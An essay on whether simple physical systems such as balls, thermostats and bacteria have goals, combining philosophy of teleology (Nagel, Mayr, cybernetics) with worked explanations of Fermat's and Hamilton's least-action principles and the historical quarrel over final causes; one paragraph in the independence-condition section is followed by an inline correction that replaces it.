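# Least Action, Free Energy and Whether Simple Physical Systems Have Goals

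## What would it mean for a simple system to have a goal?

The principle of least action and the free energy principle are two very general mathematical descriptions of how physical systems behave. According to the first, which dates from the eighteenth century, a thrown ball follows the path that makes a quantity called the action stationary, meaning that small changes to the path leave the action the same to a first approximation. The second, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston has developed since the mid-2000s, describes anything that lasts as if it were inferring the causes of what acts on it. Both make it easy to talk about physical systems as having aims. Some scientists and philosophers take that talk seriously and conclude that agency, meaning acting on the surroundings to pursue goals of one's own, comes in degrees. They attribute a rudimentary form, called proto-agency, to systems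 without life or nerves, and the biologist Michael Levin extends the scale down to particles. Others reply that the mathematics only redescribes what these systems do.

An older dispute about teleology, the explanation of a thing or event by the end it serves, underlies this one. Philosophy teachers often tell students that Descartes and his contemporaries drove teleology out of science, but biologists still use it. They say that bees huddle together in order to keep warm, and that a turtle swims ashore in order to lay her eggs. Whether such explanations could also suit much simpler things depends on what it means to have a goal.

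A ball released inside a bowl rolls back and forth until it comes to rest at the bottom. A thermostat keeps a room near 20 degrees by switching a heater on when the room gets too cold and off when it gets too warm. A bacterium in a dish swims towards a piece of sugar at the centre. It is surprisingly hard to justify the intuition that the bacterium has a goal, the thermostat perhaps has one, and the ball certainly doesn't.

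### Plasticity and persistence

The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel gave the best-known answer, in a 1961 book and again in lectures in 1977. Tugby's *Teleology* (2024) reconstructs it as two marks of goal-directedness, plasticity and persistence. Behaviour is plastic if the system can reach the same end state by different routes or from different starting positions. It is persistent if the system adjusts when pushed off course and still heads for that state. An observer can test for both without looking inside the system. The bacterium has both marks. Lee and McShea (2020) point out in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* that it finds its way to the sugar from the edge of the dish or from near the middle, and keeps heading there even though small random currents in the fluid repeatedly deflect it.

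Nagel also defined the idea more formally, in terms of a system *S*, a goal state *G*, and the parts *A*, *B*, *C* and so on whose states determine whether *S* is in *G*. Suppose that *A* changes in a way that would take *S* out of *G* if the other parts stayed as they were. Nagel called this a primary variation. *S* is goal-directed if the other parts then change so that *S* remains in *G* or returns to it. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, illustrates this with the blood of mammals, which is about 90 per cent water. After the animal drinks, the kidneys remove water from the blood faster and the muscles release less into it; after the animal sweats, the reverse happens. A system that can compensate for a wider range of primary variations is more goal-directed, so Nagel's original notion allowed for degrees.

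But the ball also passes this test. It is plastic because it reaches the bottom from any point on the side of the bowl, and persistent because it comes back when nudged. The same is true of a pendulum disturbed by a gust of wind, and of nearly everything that settles into an equilibrium.

One response is to accept that the ball is goal-directed. Tugby asks why we should not say that it is goal-directed to a lower degree than a homing missile, since the ball returns only within the narrow range of circumstances that the bowl provides. Two founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, accepted such cases in 1950, giving a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as examples of goal-directed things. Nagel objected that if the concept covered nearly every process, it "would not be differentiating, and would therefore be superfluous".

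That objection is weaker than it sounds. Every body has a mass, but the concept of mass is still useful because bodies differ in how much they have and the differences matter. A concept of goal-directedness that applied even to balls could be useful in the same way, provided that differences in degree mattered there too. Bedau's objection about faults is better. A thermostat with a bent strip may hold the room at 30 degrees just as plastically and persistently as a working one holds it at 20. If plasticity and persistence were enough for having a goal, the broken thermostat would have the goal of 30 degrees and nothing would be wrong with it.

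### The independence condition

Nagel himself tried to exclude processes that follow from simple physical law alone by adding a further condition. The variables that govern the system must be independent of one another, or "orthogonal", meaning that at any given moment each could take any value within limits, regardless of the values of the others. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, finds this requirement somewhat obscure.

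For the ball, the relevant variables are its displacement and the force that restores it. If a ball of mass *m* sits a small distance *x* from the bottom of a bowl whose curve has radius *R*, gravity pushes it back with a force of roughly *mgx/R*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The displacement determines the force, so the two cannot vary independently. Nagel contrasted this with the Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine spins a pair of weighted arms. When it speeds up, the arms swing outwards and close the steam valve, and when it slows down, they drop and open the valve. If the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, because no law of nature links them and someone had to build the connection. The same holds for a thermostat. If its wire is cut, the heater can be on or off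 whatever temperature the sensor registers.

Bedau considered several readings of the condition and found that none of them works. If it requires only that two or more independent variables govern the system, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band qualifies, because the length of the band varies with the local temperature, which is independent of gravity. If it requires two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a steel bob qualifies when there is a magnet underneath. Requiring the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring ones excludes the ball, but it also excludes the mammal, since a working regulator matches its restoring forces to the disturbing ones. Nagel had therefore amended the condition to set aside any balance that the system itself brings about. Bedau replied that a marble would no longer return to one spot if the bowl were smashed, so the intact bowl also owes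 its balance to the way its matter is arranged, just as the engine does.

Bedau seems to have a meaningfully stronger case if the condition is read literally, because in both cases the arrangement matters and the laws of nature act through it.

[Correction: the paragraph just above is garbled and should be deleted; the next one replaces it.]

If the condition is read literally, Bedau has the stronger argument, since arrangement matters in both the engine and the bowl, and the laws of nature act through it in both. But the engine, unlike the bowl, has a separate part whose state registers the error and controls a supply of energy.

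### Feedback and programs

That difference was already central to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), the paper that brought purpose into cybernetics. The paper classifies behaviour by a series of divisions. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy it puts out, and passive if all the energy comes from the immediate input, as with a thrown stone. Only active behaviour can be purposeful. On this scheme the rolling ball's behaviour is not purposeful, because its energy comes from whatever lifted or pushed it.

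Purposeful behaviour may or may not involve feedback while it is under way. A frog strikes at a fly too fast for any signal from the fly to correct the movement, but a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism corrects its course as it travels. The torpedo uses negative feedback, meaning that the difference between its present state and the goal controls what it does next, in a way that reduces the difference. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour of this kind. An amoeba following a source is teleological in this sense. So is a cat that runs to where a mouse is about to be, but at a higher level, because the cat also predicts. A clock is not teleological, however orderly its movement, because it has no final condition towards which it works.

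This account is attractive because the system responds to an error that exists now, so the future does not have to affect the present. The account also explains a characteristic way of failing. A machine that corrects too strongly overshoots, corrects again, and swings more and more widely until it misses, much as the hand of a patient with damage to the cerebellum shakes harder as a glass of water nears the mouth.

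But Rosenblueth and colleagues defined purpose loosely. They called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and they conceded that this was vague. Lee and McShea recall another difficulty, which the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised in 1959. People have searched for the Holy Grail without any signal from it to guide them. A thermostat avoids this objection because it needs only a temperature reading and a setting to compare it with, but that setting came from whoever turned the dial.

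In *The Idea of Teleology*, the biologist Ernst Mayr (1992) argued that a process is goal-directed because of the mechanism that starts it, and that feedback only improves the precision with which it reaches the goal. He separated two kinds of process that philosophers had confused. Teleomatic processes come to an end through natural law alone. A falling stone stops when it hits the ground, a river runs into the sea, and hot iron, like a cup of tea, stops cooling when it reaches room temperature. "They may have an end point but they never have a goal," Mayr wrote. Teleonomic processes are directed by a program, meaning coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it towards a goal. The program is material and exists before the process begins, so this account too does not require the future to affect the present. The bacterium's swimming is teleonomic, while the ball's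 rolling is teleomatic. Mayr was at first willing to count human artefacts as teleonomic, but by 1992 he regarded them only as analogues, so on his later view the thermostat has only something that resembles a goal.

On Mayr's account, whether a system has a goal depends on what counts as a program. Nagel objected that the knee-jerk reflex runs on a program but has no goal. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (Suppes, 2012) explains that the reflex lacks persistence. Mayr answered that some reflexes, such as the blink that protects the eye, do have goals, and that others may be by-products with no function, like the sound of the heart. He also rejected the suggestion that a stone is "programmed" to fall because we can predict that it will. By that reasoning, he replied, a stone that killed a walker in the mountains would have been programmed to kill.

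Nagel also objected that nobody decides whether a process is goal-directed by inspecting its program. Okasha rightly finds this unpersuasive, because how we recognise a goal-directed process is a separate question from what makes it goal-directed. The science writer Philip Ball raises a more serious doubt in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution* (2023). If "program" covers genes, nervous systems and learned habits, then saying that an organism has one may mean little more than saying that it has goals and some means of pursuing them.

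### What agency adds

Bedau thought the missing ingredient was value. Imagine an animal whose organ of balance consists of a marble-like body in a bowl-like cavity. The body moves exactly as a marble would in a kitchen bowl, but its settling benefits the animal, so it is part of a goal-directed system. If Bedau is right, we can't tell whether a thing has a goal from its motion alone. We also need a theory of what can be good for what, and Bedau admits that his proposal may mean giving up on a purely descriptive account of goal-directedness.

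In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed a definition of agency that tries to find the value inside the system's own organisation. It sets three conditions. The first is individuality, which means that the system itself must produce the boundary between it and its surroundings, rather than an observer drawing it. The second is that the system must be an active source of its interactions with the environment. The third is normativity, which means that the system regulates this activity by norms, so that the activity can go well or badly for the system itself. An agent therefore adjusts its interactions with its environment in ways that help it continue to exist.

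The thermostat fits this definition poorly. A factory made its boundary, and if the room freezes, the occupants suffer, not the thermostat. A bacterium builds and repairs its own membrane, uses its own energy to swim, and dies if it goes wrong for long enough. The definition does not require life, and its proponents thought that even models of very primitive cells could meet it. For single actions, Barandiaran and Rama later added in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness* that something must start the action in relation to a goal, adjust it along the way, and end it because the goal has been reached or given up. The ball does not meet the last requirement, because it stops only when friction has used up its energy.

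So a thing might be goal-directed without being an agent, and the thermostat is the obvious candidate. Even if a droplet is goal-directed, it would take a further argument to show that it is an agent.

### Three claims to keep apart

Okasha asks whether statements about goals in biology are literally true, reflect a bias toward seeing nature in human terms, or are useful without needing to be true. For simple physical systems, it helps to separate three claims, because evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another.

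The strongest claim is that a system literally has a goal, and would have it even if nobody had ever described it. The weakest is that someone can describe the system as if it had one. Such descriptions are easy to give, because anyone who knows where a process ends can name that state as its aim. For example, a ball in a bowl moves as if it wanted to be at the bottom. The third claim, between these two, is that describing the system this way explains something, by making sense of behaviour or predicting it when we could not do so from the forces alone.

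Philip Ball illustrates the last claim with a cannonball and a pigeon dropped from the Tower of Pisa. Newton's laws predict the cannonball's path. The pigeon obeys the same laws, but to predict even that it will not hit the ground, we have to suppose that it has some interest in avoiding the ground. The philosopher Daniel Dennett turned this kind of reasoning into a general method called the intentional stance. We treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and see whether the resulting predictions succeed. Their success doesn't settle whether the thing literally has a goal. The method doesn't help with the ball in the bowl, because we can already predict its whole path from gravity and the shape of the bowl.

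Nagel himself was unsure how firm the line is. Suppes quotes a 1961 passage in which Nagel recalls that scholars before Newton thought stones fell and smoke rose to reach their natural places, and that these goals disappeared from physics as knowledge improved. Nagel also observed that physicists can state classical mechanics in teleological language, using principles such as least action, and he took this as a reason to doubt that such language identifies anything special about life. Those who attribute agency to the simplest physical systems draw a bolder conclusion from similar mathematics. They argue that particles and droplets have a small degree of the agency that bacteria and people have more of. Their critics reply that the equations restate what such systems do, and that a goal in the restatement need not exist in the system.

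## How does the principle of least action work?

The earliest principles of this kind were about light. Around the first century AD, Hero of Alexandria showed that when light bounces off a flat mirror, it takes the shortest path from lamp to mirror to eye. But the shortest-path rule does not explain refraction, the bending of light as it passes from one material into another. A ray that enters water at a slant bends at the surface, although a straight line would be shorter. Marin Cureau de la Chambre raised this objection in a treatise in 1657 and sent a copy to the mathematician Pierre de Fermat. Fermat answered in 1662 that light takes the path of least time.

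### Light at a water surface

Light travels about 1.33 times as fast in air as in water. Light going from a lamp above a pond to a coin at the bottom saves time by travelling a little farther in the air and a little less far in the water than it would on a straight line. A lifeguard who runs faster than he swims can save time in the same way, by running along the beach before he enters the water. If the detour is too long, it takes more time than the straight path.

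Fowler, in *Fermat’s Principle of Least Time*, finds the best crossing point for light entering glass, and the same steps work for water. Suppose the ray makes an angle θ₁ with the vertical in air and θ₂ in water, and we move the crossing point a small distance *d* along the surface, away from the lamp. The light now travels an extra *d* sin θ₁ in air, but *d* sin θ₂ less in water. If its speeds in air and water are *c* and *v*, the travel time changes by

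*d* sin θ₁ / *c* − *d* sin θ₂ / *v*.

On the quickest path this change must be zero to a first approximation, since otherwise a small shift one way or the other would make the trip quicker. This gives sin θ₁ / sin θ₂ = *c*/*v*, which is Snell's law of refraction. A ray that meets the water at 45 degrees from the vertical continues at about 32 degrees.

Fermat's explanation works only if light is slower in water than in air. Isaac Newton thought that light was a stream of particles, which would have to move faster in water, because a ray could bend towards the vertical only if something at the surface pulled the particles in and sped them up. Nobody could measure the speed of light in water until the nineteenth century, when it turned out to be slower than in air. Before then, according to *On the formulations of the Fermat principle in general relativity and beyond* (2026), people also objected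 that the principle attributed rationality to nature, since light seemed to have to choose among all the possible paths.

### The action of a thrown ball

In the eighteenth century, Pierre Louis Maupertuis, Leonhard Euler and Joseph-Louis Lagrange extended the idea from light to moving bodies. Physicists now mostly use a version that William Rowan Hamilton published in the 1830s. It replaces travel time with a quantity built from energy. For a body of mass *m* at position *x*, the Lagrangian *L* is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy:

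*L* = ½*mẋ*² − *V*(*x*),

where *ẋ* is the velocity and *V*(*x*) is the potential energy at *x*. The mechanical action *S* is the Lagrangian added up over the whole journey, from a start time *t*₁ to an end time *t*₂:

*S* = ∫ *L* d*t*.

The action, *S*, is measured in joule-seconds. Hamilton's principle states that, of all the paths from a given place at time *t*₁ to a given place at time *t*₂, a body follows one for which *S* is stationary. Gray and Taylor stress in *When action is not least* (2007) that the trial paths need not be physically possible. These paths may even violate the conservation of energy, as long as they start and finish at the right places and times.

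Take a 1 kg ball that leaves the ground and returns to it 2 seconds later, and let gravity be 10 m/s². Its potential energy at height *x* is 10*x* joules. One family of trial paths is

*x* = *a*(2*t* − *t*²),

which starts at zero, reaches a height of *a* metres after 1 second, and comes back to zero at 2 seconds. The velocity on such a path is 2*a*(1 − *t*). The kinetic energy, added up over the 2 seconds, comes to 4*a*²/3 and the potential energy to 40*a*/3, so the action is

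*S* = (4*a*² − 40*a*)/3.

| Height of the trial path (m) | Action (joule-seconds) |
|---|---|
| 3 | −28.0 |
| 4 | −32.0 |
| 5 | −33.3 |
| 6 | −32.0 |
| 7 | −28.0 |

The action is least for the path that peaks at 5 metres. Newton's laws give the same height, because a ball that stays up for 2 seconds must leave the ground at 10 m/s, and at that speed it rises 5 metres. The action hardly changes near the true path. A path that peaks 1 metre too high has 1.33 joule-seconds more action, but one that peaks 10 centimetres too high has only 0.013 more.

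Paths of other shapes have a higher action. If the ball rose at a steady speed for 1 second and fell at the same speed for another, the action would be at least −25. For a path shaped like half a sine wave, the lowest action is −32.9, at a height of 5.16 metres, which is still above −33.3.

*A special lecture*, a chapter of Richard Feynman's undergraduate physics course, explains the ball's path as a balance between height and speed. Time spent high up lowers the action because potential energy is subtracted. But the ball has only 2 seconds, so to get much higher it would have to move much faster, and the extra kinetic energy would raise the action by more than the extra height would lower it.

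If no force acts, the action depends only on kinetic energy, and it is smallest when the body keeps a constant speed. A 1 kg body that covers 2 metres in 2 seconds at 1 m/s has an action of 1 joule-second. If it covers the first 1.5 metres in one second and the remaining half metre in the next, the action is 1.25 joule-seconds. Any variation in speed over the same distance and time raises the action, because kinetic energy depends on the square of the speed.

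In *Hamilton's principle*, Rojo (2005) explains the minus sign by comparing the moving particle with an elastic string at rest. For a ball, the imagined string lies along the graph of height against time, with its ends pinned. The string stretches more where the curve is steeper, so its elastic energy corresponds to the kinetic energy. The minus sign in front of *V* reverses gravity, so every piece of the string is pulled upwards. The string settles into an arch, which is the graph of the ball's flight.

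### From the whole path to each moment

Hamilton's principle applies to a body's whole path, while Newton's second law relates the force on a body to its acceleration at one moment. For a body moving in a potential, each law can be derived from the other.

Suppose that *x*(*t*) is the true path, and add a small deviation η(*t*) to it. The deviation can have any shape, provided that it is zero at the start and at the end. Write *V*′ for the slope of the potential energy and η̇ for the rate at which the deviation changes. To a first approximation, the action changes by

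δ*S* = ∫ (*mẋ*η̇ − *V*′(*x*)η) d*t*.

This has to be zero for every deviation, but it is hard to use as it stands, because it contains both η and its rate of change. Integration by parts removes η̇. It also produces an extra term that depends only on the two ends of the path, where η is zero, so that term vanishes. What remains is

δ*S* = −∫ (*mẍ* + *V*′(*x*))η d*t*,

where *ẍ* is the acceleration. Now choose a deviation that is zero except for a brief blip around one moment. The integral can vanish only if the expression in brackets is zero at that moment. Since we could have put the blip anywhere, the expression must be zero throughout the journey:

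*mẍ* = −*V*′(*x*).

The right-hand side is the force, so this is Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration. For the ball, *V*′ is 10 and the acceleration is −10 m/s². The only path with that acceleration that is on the ground at 0 and 2 seconds is *x* = 5(2*t* − *t*²), the best path in the table. The same steps for a general Lagrangian give the Euler–Lagrange equation,

d/d*t* (∂*L*/∂*ẋ*) = ∂*L*/∂*x*.

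The argument also runs backwards. If a path obeys Newton's law at every moment, the bracket is zero throughout and the action is stationary.

Feynman gives a less formal reason why a law about the whole path leads to a law about each moment. If the action of a whole path is as small as possible, the action of every piece of it must be too, since otherwise we could replace that piece with one that has less action and lower the total. On a very short piece, only the nearby slope of the potential energy matters, and that slope gives the local force.

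The two methods need different information. To use Newton's law, we give the ball's position and velocity at the start and work forwards. To use Hamilton's principle, we have to specify in advance where and when the ball lands.

We also have to supply the right Lagrangian. For particles that move close to the speed of light, the kinetic energy minus the potential energy gives the wrong motion. The Lagrangian of a free particle is then −*mc*²√(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *c* is the speed of light and *v* the particle's speed, which is not its kinetic energy. In *A special lecture*, Feynman says that physicists find the correct action by trial and error, and that this is the same problem as finding the laws of motion.

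### When the action is not least

The derivation used only the fact that the first-order change is zero. That is true at the bottom of a valley, but also at a saddle point, where the ground rises in some directions and falls in others. To find out which of these a path is, we need the second-order change in the action:

½ ∫ (*m*η̇² − *V*″(*x*)η²) d*t*.

Here *V*″ is the rate at which the slope of the potential energy changes with position. For the thrown ball, *V*″ is zero because gravity is equally strong at every height the ball reaches. The integral is then never negative, so the ball's action is the least possible, however long the flight.

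In a bowl, things are different. Let the 1 kg ball slide without friction near the bottom of a bowl whose curve has a radius *R* of 1 metre. Since the restoring force is proportional to the displacement, the ball is a harmonic oscillator, like a weight on a spring. Its rate of oscillation ω satisfies ω² = *g*/*R* = 10, and a complete swing takes about 2 seconds. Suppose that we follow it for a time *T* and try the deviation ε sin(π*t*/*T*), a single hump of height ε. The action changes by

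(*mT*ε²/4) × ((π/*T*)² − ω²).

If *T* is less than half a period, which is about 1 second here, the change in action is positive. A 10-centimetre hump lasting half a second raises the action by about 0.037 joule-seconds. If *T* is more than half a period, the change is negative. The same hump lasting 1.5 seconds lowers the action by about 0.021 joule-seconds. But over the same 1.5 seconds, a deviation with two humps, one on each side of the true path, still raises the action by about 0.028, so the true path is a saddle point.

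This holds for every motion of the ball in the bowl, and even when the ball is at rest. If the ball lies at the bottom for 1.5 seconds, its action is zero. An imaginary path on which it swung out 10 centimetres and back in that time would have an action of −0.021. So a ball at rest in its supposed goal state does not have the smallest possible action.

At exactly half a period, the single hump makes no difference to the action, because balls sent off from the bottom at different speeds all return to it half a period later. Each follows a true path between the same two events, so Hamilton's principle doesn't determine a single path here, and we also need to know the starting speed.

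Gray and Taylor show that something similar happens in most potentials. They define the kinetic focus as the event where a neighbouring true path first meets the original one again, in the limit as the two paths merge. The action is a minimum if the journey ends before this focus and a saddle point if it ends after. For a planet on an elliptical orbit, the focus comes after one full revolution, so the Earth's action is a minimum only over stretches shorter than a year.

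Their example of a rubber band on a slippery globe makes this easier to see. If the band runs from the north pole along a meridian and stops short of the south pole, it snaps back after a sideways pull because it already follows the shortest route. If it runs past the south pole and partway up the other side, a sideways pull makes it slip round to a shorter route.

The action is never a true maximum. We can add tiny, very rapid wiggles to the middle of any path. They add a lot of kinetic energy and hardly change the potential energy, so the action goes up. Lagrange wrote that the action could be a maximum, and Gray and Taylor found the same mistake in about two dozen textbooks and in their own earlier work.

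Fermat's principle of least time needs the same correction. In a round room of radius 1 metre with a mirrored wall, a lamp hangs half a metre to the left of the centre, and an observer's eye is at the same height, half a metre to the right. One ray goes from the lamp to the point of the wall directly in front of the centre and from there to the eye, a distance of 2.236 metres. Moving the point of reflection 10 degrees around the wall in either direction shortens the distance to 2.231 metres. So this ray takes the longest of the one-bounce routes that reflect off the wall at that height.

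Tan, Ranasinghe and Edwards (2014), in *On Principle of Fermat in refraction of light*, argue that such cases don't require adding longest paths to the principle, because any mirror is flat if we look at a small enough piece of it, and light reflected from a flat mirror takes the least time. But a flat mirror in the same place would give the neighbouring paths different travel times. The word "stationary" covers both mirrors, so there is no need to replace one with the other. Gray and Taylor also object to calling such a path a maximum, but for a better reason, which is that a detour on the way to the wall would make the journey even longer.

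### Why the stationary path?

The derivation shows that Hamilton's principle agrees with Newton's law, but it doesn't explain why stationary paths matter. For light, they matter because light is a wave. Waves spread out from the lamp in every direction and reach the coin in the pond by many routes. Waves that arrive in step reinforce each other, and those that arrive out of step cancel.

Near the path of least time, a small shift in the route makes almost no difference to the travel time, so the waves arrive nearly in step. Further away, the same shift makes a much bigger difference, and the waves from neighbouring routes cancel. Fowler calculates that a wave whose route crosses the surface at a distance *x* from the best crossing point arrives out of step by an angle of roughly *Ax*², where *A* depends on the wavelength and the layout. Nearly all the light that reaches the coin comes from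 a strip about 1/√*A* wide. For green light that travels 1 metre in air and 1 metre in water, the strip is about a third of a millimetre wide, so the light looks like a thin ray.

An experiment supports this account. In the early nineteenth century, Augustin-Jean Fresnel worked out how waves with different phases combine. The mathematician Siméon Poisson pointed out that, if Fresnel was right, there should be a bright spot in the middle of a sphere's shadow, because waves from all around the sphere's edge would arrive there in step. Poisson thought this was absurd, but François Arago did the experiment in Paris and found the spot.

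In quantum mechanics, a similar rule applies to matter. Feynman worked out this approach in his 1942 doctoral thesis, later published as Feynman (2005). To find the probability that a particle gets from one event to another, we consider every path between them, including absurd ones. Each path contributes an arrow of the same length, pointing at the angle *S*/ħ, where *S* is the mechanical action of that path and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. We add up the arrows, and the probability is the square of the total's length.

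For the 1 kg ball, a trial path that is 1 metre too high has an extra action of 1.33 joule-seconds, which turns its arrow through more than 10³⁴ radians. The arrow of a slightly different path points in a completely different direction, so the contributions from such paths cancel. Within the family of trial paths in the table, an arrow is within one radian of the true path's arrow only if the path's height is right to about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, a hundredth of the size of a proton. For an electron on the same 2-second flight, with no forces other than gravity, the margin would be about 9 millimetres. This is why balls have definite paths for all practical purposes, while electrons often do not.

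An obstacle that blocks some of the routes also removes contributions that would have cancelled others. This is why light and electrons spread out when they pass through a narrow slit.

The sum over paths also explains why a saddle point works as well as a minimum. The arrows line up wherever the action is flat to a first approximation, even if some other path has a lower action. No step in the calculation compares the paths and selects one, although Feynman told students that a particle "smells" the neighbouring paths and chooses the one with the least action. All the paths contribute according to the same rule, and the stationary path stands out because its neighbours reinforce it. The rule gives the right probabilities whether or not we believe that the particle really travels along every path.

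### Friction

Not every system has an ordinary Lagrangian. *Between Laws and Models* (Butterfield 2004), an introduction to this kind of mechanics for philosophers, presents Hamilton's principle for systems that are "monogenic" and "holonomic". A system is monogenic if all the forces that drive it come from a single function, such as the potential energy. It is holonomic if we can write every constraint on its motion as an equation relating the positions of its parts, and possibly the time. A bead on a wire is holonomic because the shape of the wire determines where the bead can be. A ball that rolls on a table without slipping isn't, because the constraint links its velocity to its spin but still allows it to reach any place on the table in any orientation.

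Friction breaks the first condition. When a ball slides through the bottom of the bowl, friction pushes against its motion, so the direction of the force depends on which way the ball is moving. A potential energy *V*(*x*) assigns only one force to each position, so no choice of *V*(*x*) can produce friction. For some kinds of friction, but not all, mathematicians can get round this by changing the Lagrangian. For a weight on a spring with friction proportional to its speed, multiplying the usual Lagrangian by a factor that grows exponentially with time gives the right equation of motion, but the new Lagrangian is no longer the kinetic energy minus the potential energy.

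The ball in the bowl seemed to have a goal because it comes to rest at the bottom from any starting point. It comes to rest only because of friction, without which it would swing back and forth for ever. The ordinary principle of least action does not account for friction, so it describes the ball's swinging but not the settling that looks goal-directed.

In *A special lecture*, Feynman replies that friction is not fundamental. It appears only because we ignore the molecules of the ball, the bowl and the air, which take up the energy the ball loses. If we included all of them, there would be no friction, and the whole system would obey an action principle. That is true, but the bottom of the bowl would then have no special place in the principle. The equations would also allow the reverse, in which molecules happened to push together and set a resting ball in motion. To explain why we see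 balls stop but never see them start this way, we have to add the statistical fact that there are vastly more ways to spread the energy among the molecules than to keep it in the ball. Physicists who study systems with friction and random noise often use a different quantity, the stochastic action, which measures how improbable a path is.

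## Does least action show that nature has aims?

Applying Hamilton's principle to a thrown ball resembles planning a journey. We specify where and when the ball will land before we work out how it gets there. We then compare its real path with paths it never takes, and the real one often has the least action. This resemblance may suggest that the ball is trying to reach its landing place, or that somebody arranged nature so that it would get there with the least action.

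In older terminology, a thing's final cause is the end it serves, and its efficient cause is whatever sets it moving. In the seventeenth century, people were already arguing about which of the two explains the path of light.

### The quarrel over refraction

Descartes had explained refraction by an efficient cause. As Stern recounts in *A Sharper Image* (2020), Descartes compared light to a tennis ball that keeps its sideways speed when it enters a new material, while its total speed changes to a value that depends on the material. Fermat's principle of least time included no such mechanism. Descartes had died by the time Fermat published it, and his editor, Claude Clerselier, replied for him in a letter of 6 May 1662.

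In *Clerselier a Fermat*, Clerselier called least time a "moral" principle, not a physical one. He wrote that light moves as it does because of the force in it and the condition of the bodies it meets. He argued that the shortness of a journey could cause something only if nature had knowledge, but nature acts without foresight or choice. He also asked why nature should save time rather than distance, since the straight line is always shorter in length, and who would decide between the two.

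His best argument is about the moment when the ray reaches the water. From there, it could reach any underwater point on a circle centred on its point of entry in the same time, so a preference for speed gives it no reason to turn one way more than another. To head for a particular point, it would have to remember where it had started and that it had orders to find the quickest route from there.

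Clerselier was right that a ray has no such memory, but refraction doesn't require one. The angle at which the ray meets the water determines the angle at which it continues, whatever lies at the bottom of the pond. If we move the coin, that ray's path stays the same, and a different ray reaches the coin because the lamp sends out light in every direction. Each ray takes the quickest route to the point where it ends up, and we call one of those points the destination because we put a coin there.

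At the end of the letter, Clerselier offered as a compromise to agree that nature always takes the quickest way, if this meant the quickest way possible given all the causes at work. On that reading the principle can't fail, because any route the light took would count as the quickest. Fermat answered later that month that he had never claimed to be in nature's confidence and had only offered some help with the geometry.

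In 1850 Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air, as Fermat had assumed. So the explanation by pushes had been wrong, and the one that seemed to involve a purpose had given the right speeds. That is awkward for anyone who thinks that efficient causes always make better physics. But the measurement supported Fermat's assumption about speed, not the idea that light has intentions, and by then the wave theory could explain light's path without them.

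In the 1680s Leibniz argued that everything in nature has a complete explanation by efficient causes and another by final causes, or purposes, and that looking for final causes is often the easier way to discover a law. Refraction was one of his main examples. But he meant God's purposes, which a ray of light could serve without having any of its own.

### A thrifty creator

In 1744, as Butterfield recounts, Maupertuis announced an obscure form of the principle of least action and claimed that nature always makes the action as small as possible. He took this economy as evidence for the existence of God. Euler published a precise theorem the same year. Terekhovich's *Metaphysics of the Principle of Least Action* (2015) lists Euler among those who attributed nature's economy to God's perfection, but the theorem doesn't depend on that belief. Lagrange, who extended the theorem to systems of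 many interacting bodies, did not think it reflected any real economy in nature.

Euler and Lagrange's version differs from Hamilton's. All the trial paths have the same energy and run between the same two places, but their arrival times can vary. The quantity we compare is the kinetic energy added up over the journey, which makes it easy to check whether the actual path has the smallest total.

With gravity at 10 m/s² as before, a 1 kg ball thrown at 3 m/s forwards and 10 m/s upwards lands 6 metres away after 2 seconds. Thrown at 10 m/s forwards and 3 m/s upwards, it lands in the same place after 0.6 seconds. The two throws have the same total speed and so the same energy. But the kinetic energy summed over the flight time is 42.3 joule-seconds for the high throw and 30.9 for the low one. Both flights obey the principle of least action, because it requires only that this quantity be stationary.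 If nature aimed to minimise it, a ball could not follow the high arc when a low one with the same energy would reach the same place.

Hamilton made the general point in 1833, when he objected that "the quantity pretended to be economized is in fact often lavishly expended".

Whether nature looks thrifty or extravagant also depends on how we write the quantity. In relativity, the action of a free particle is −*mc*² multiplied by the time that passes on a clock travelling with it. Because of the minus sign, the path with the least action is the one on which the most time passes. Terekhovich cites the physicist Edwin Taylor, who calls this the principle of maximal ageing. It also holds, to a very good approximation, for a ball under gravity. A clock on a ball that flies straight up and comes back after 2 seconds gains about 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ seconds relative to a clock on the ground. If the ball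 had gone 1 metre higher or lower in the same time, its clock would have gained slightly less.

Even if Maupertuis had been right that nature always minimizes action, the aim would belong to the creator. A ball could serve a creator's purpose without having that purpose itself, just as a thermostat can serve its maker's purposes without sharing them.

By the late nineteenth century physicists had mostly dropped the theology, but they valued the principle more than ever because it also worked for electricity and magnetism, and later for relativity. Max Planck thought that, of all the general laws of physics, it might be said "to come nearest to that final ideal goal of theoretical research", but he did not conclude that nature has aims. According to Terekhovich, Planck saw final causes here as another, equally valid form of ordinary causal explanation. The physicist Ernst Mach was more dismissive.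 He thought the principle only economized our thinking, because it let people describe motion briefly but added nothing to Newton's laws.

### Which formulation comes first?

Butterfield thinks the mathematics gives us a strong reason to reject final causes here, whatever we think of them in general. Hamilton's principle is equivalent to a set of equations of motion, and we need only the initial positions and velocities to solve them. The initial state and the equations therefore determine the path. The path in turn determines the value of the action, so the action need not explain anything.

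But his argument shows at most that the reading in terms of efficient causes is, as he concludes, "surely just as good" as the other. We can derive the equations and the principle from each other, so we can't tell from their equivalence which is fundamental. Terekhovich makes this point against those who treat the principle as a mere mathematical by-product. He also recalls Feynman's remark that three ways of stating the law of gravitation, one of them a minimum principle, are scientifically equivalent but not equally helpful for guessing new laws.

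The equations of motion don't give earlier causes priority over later ones, either. We can work out how somebody threw the ball from its position and velocity when it lands, just as easily as we can work out the landing from the throw.

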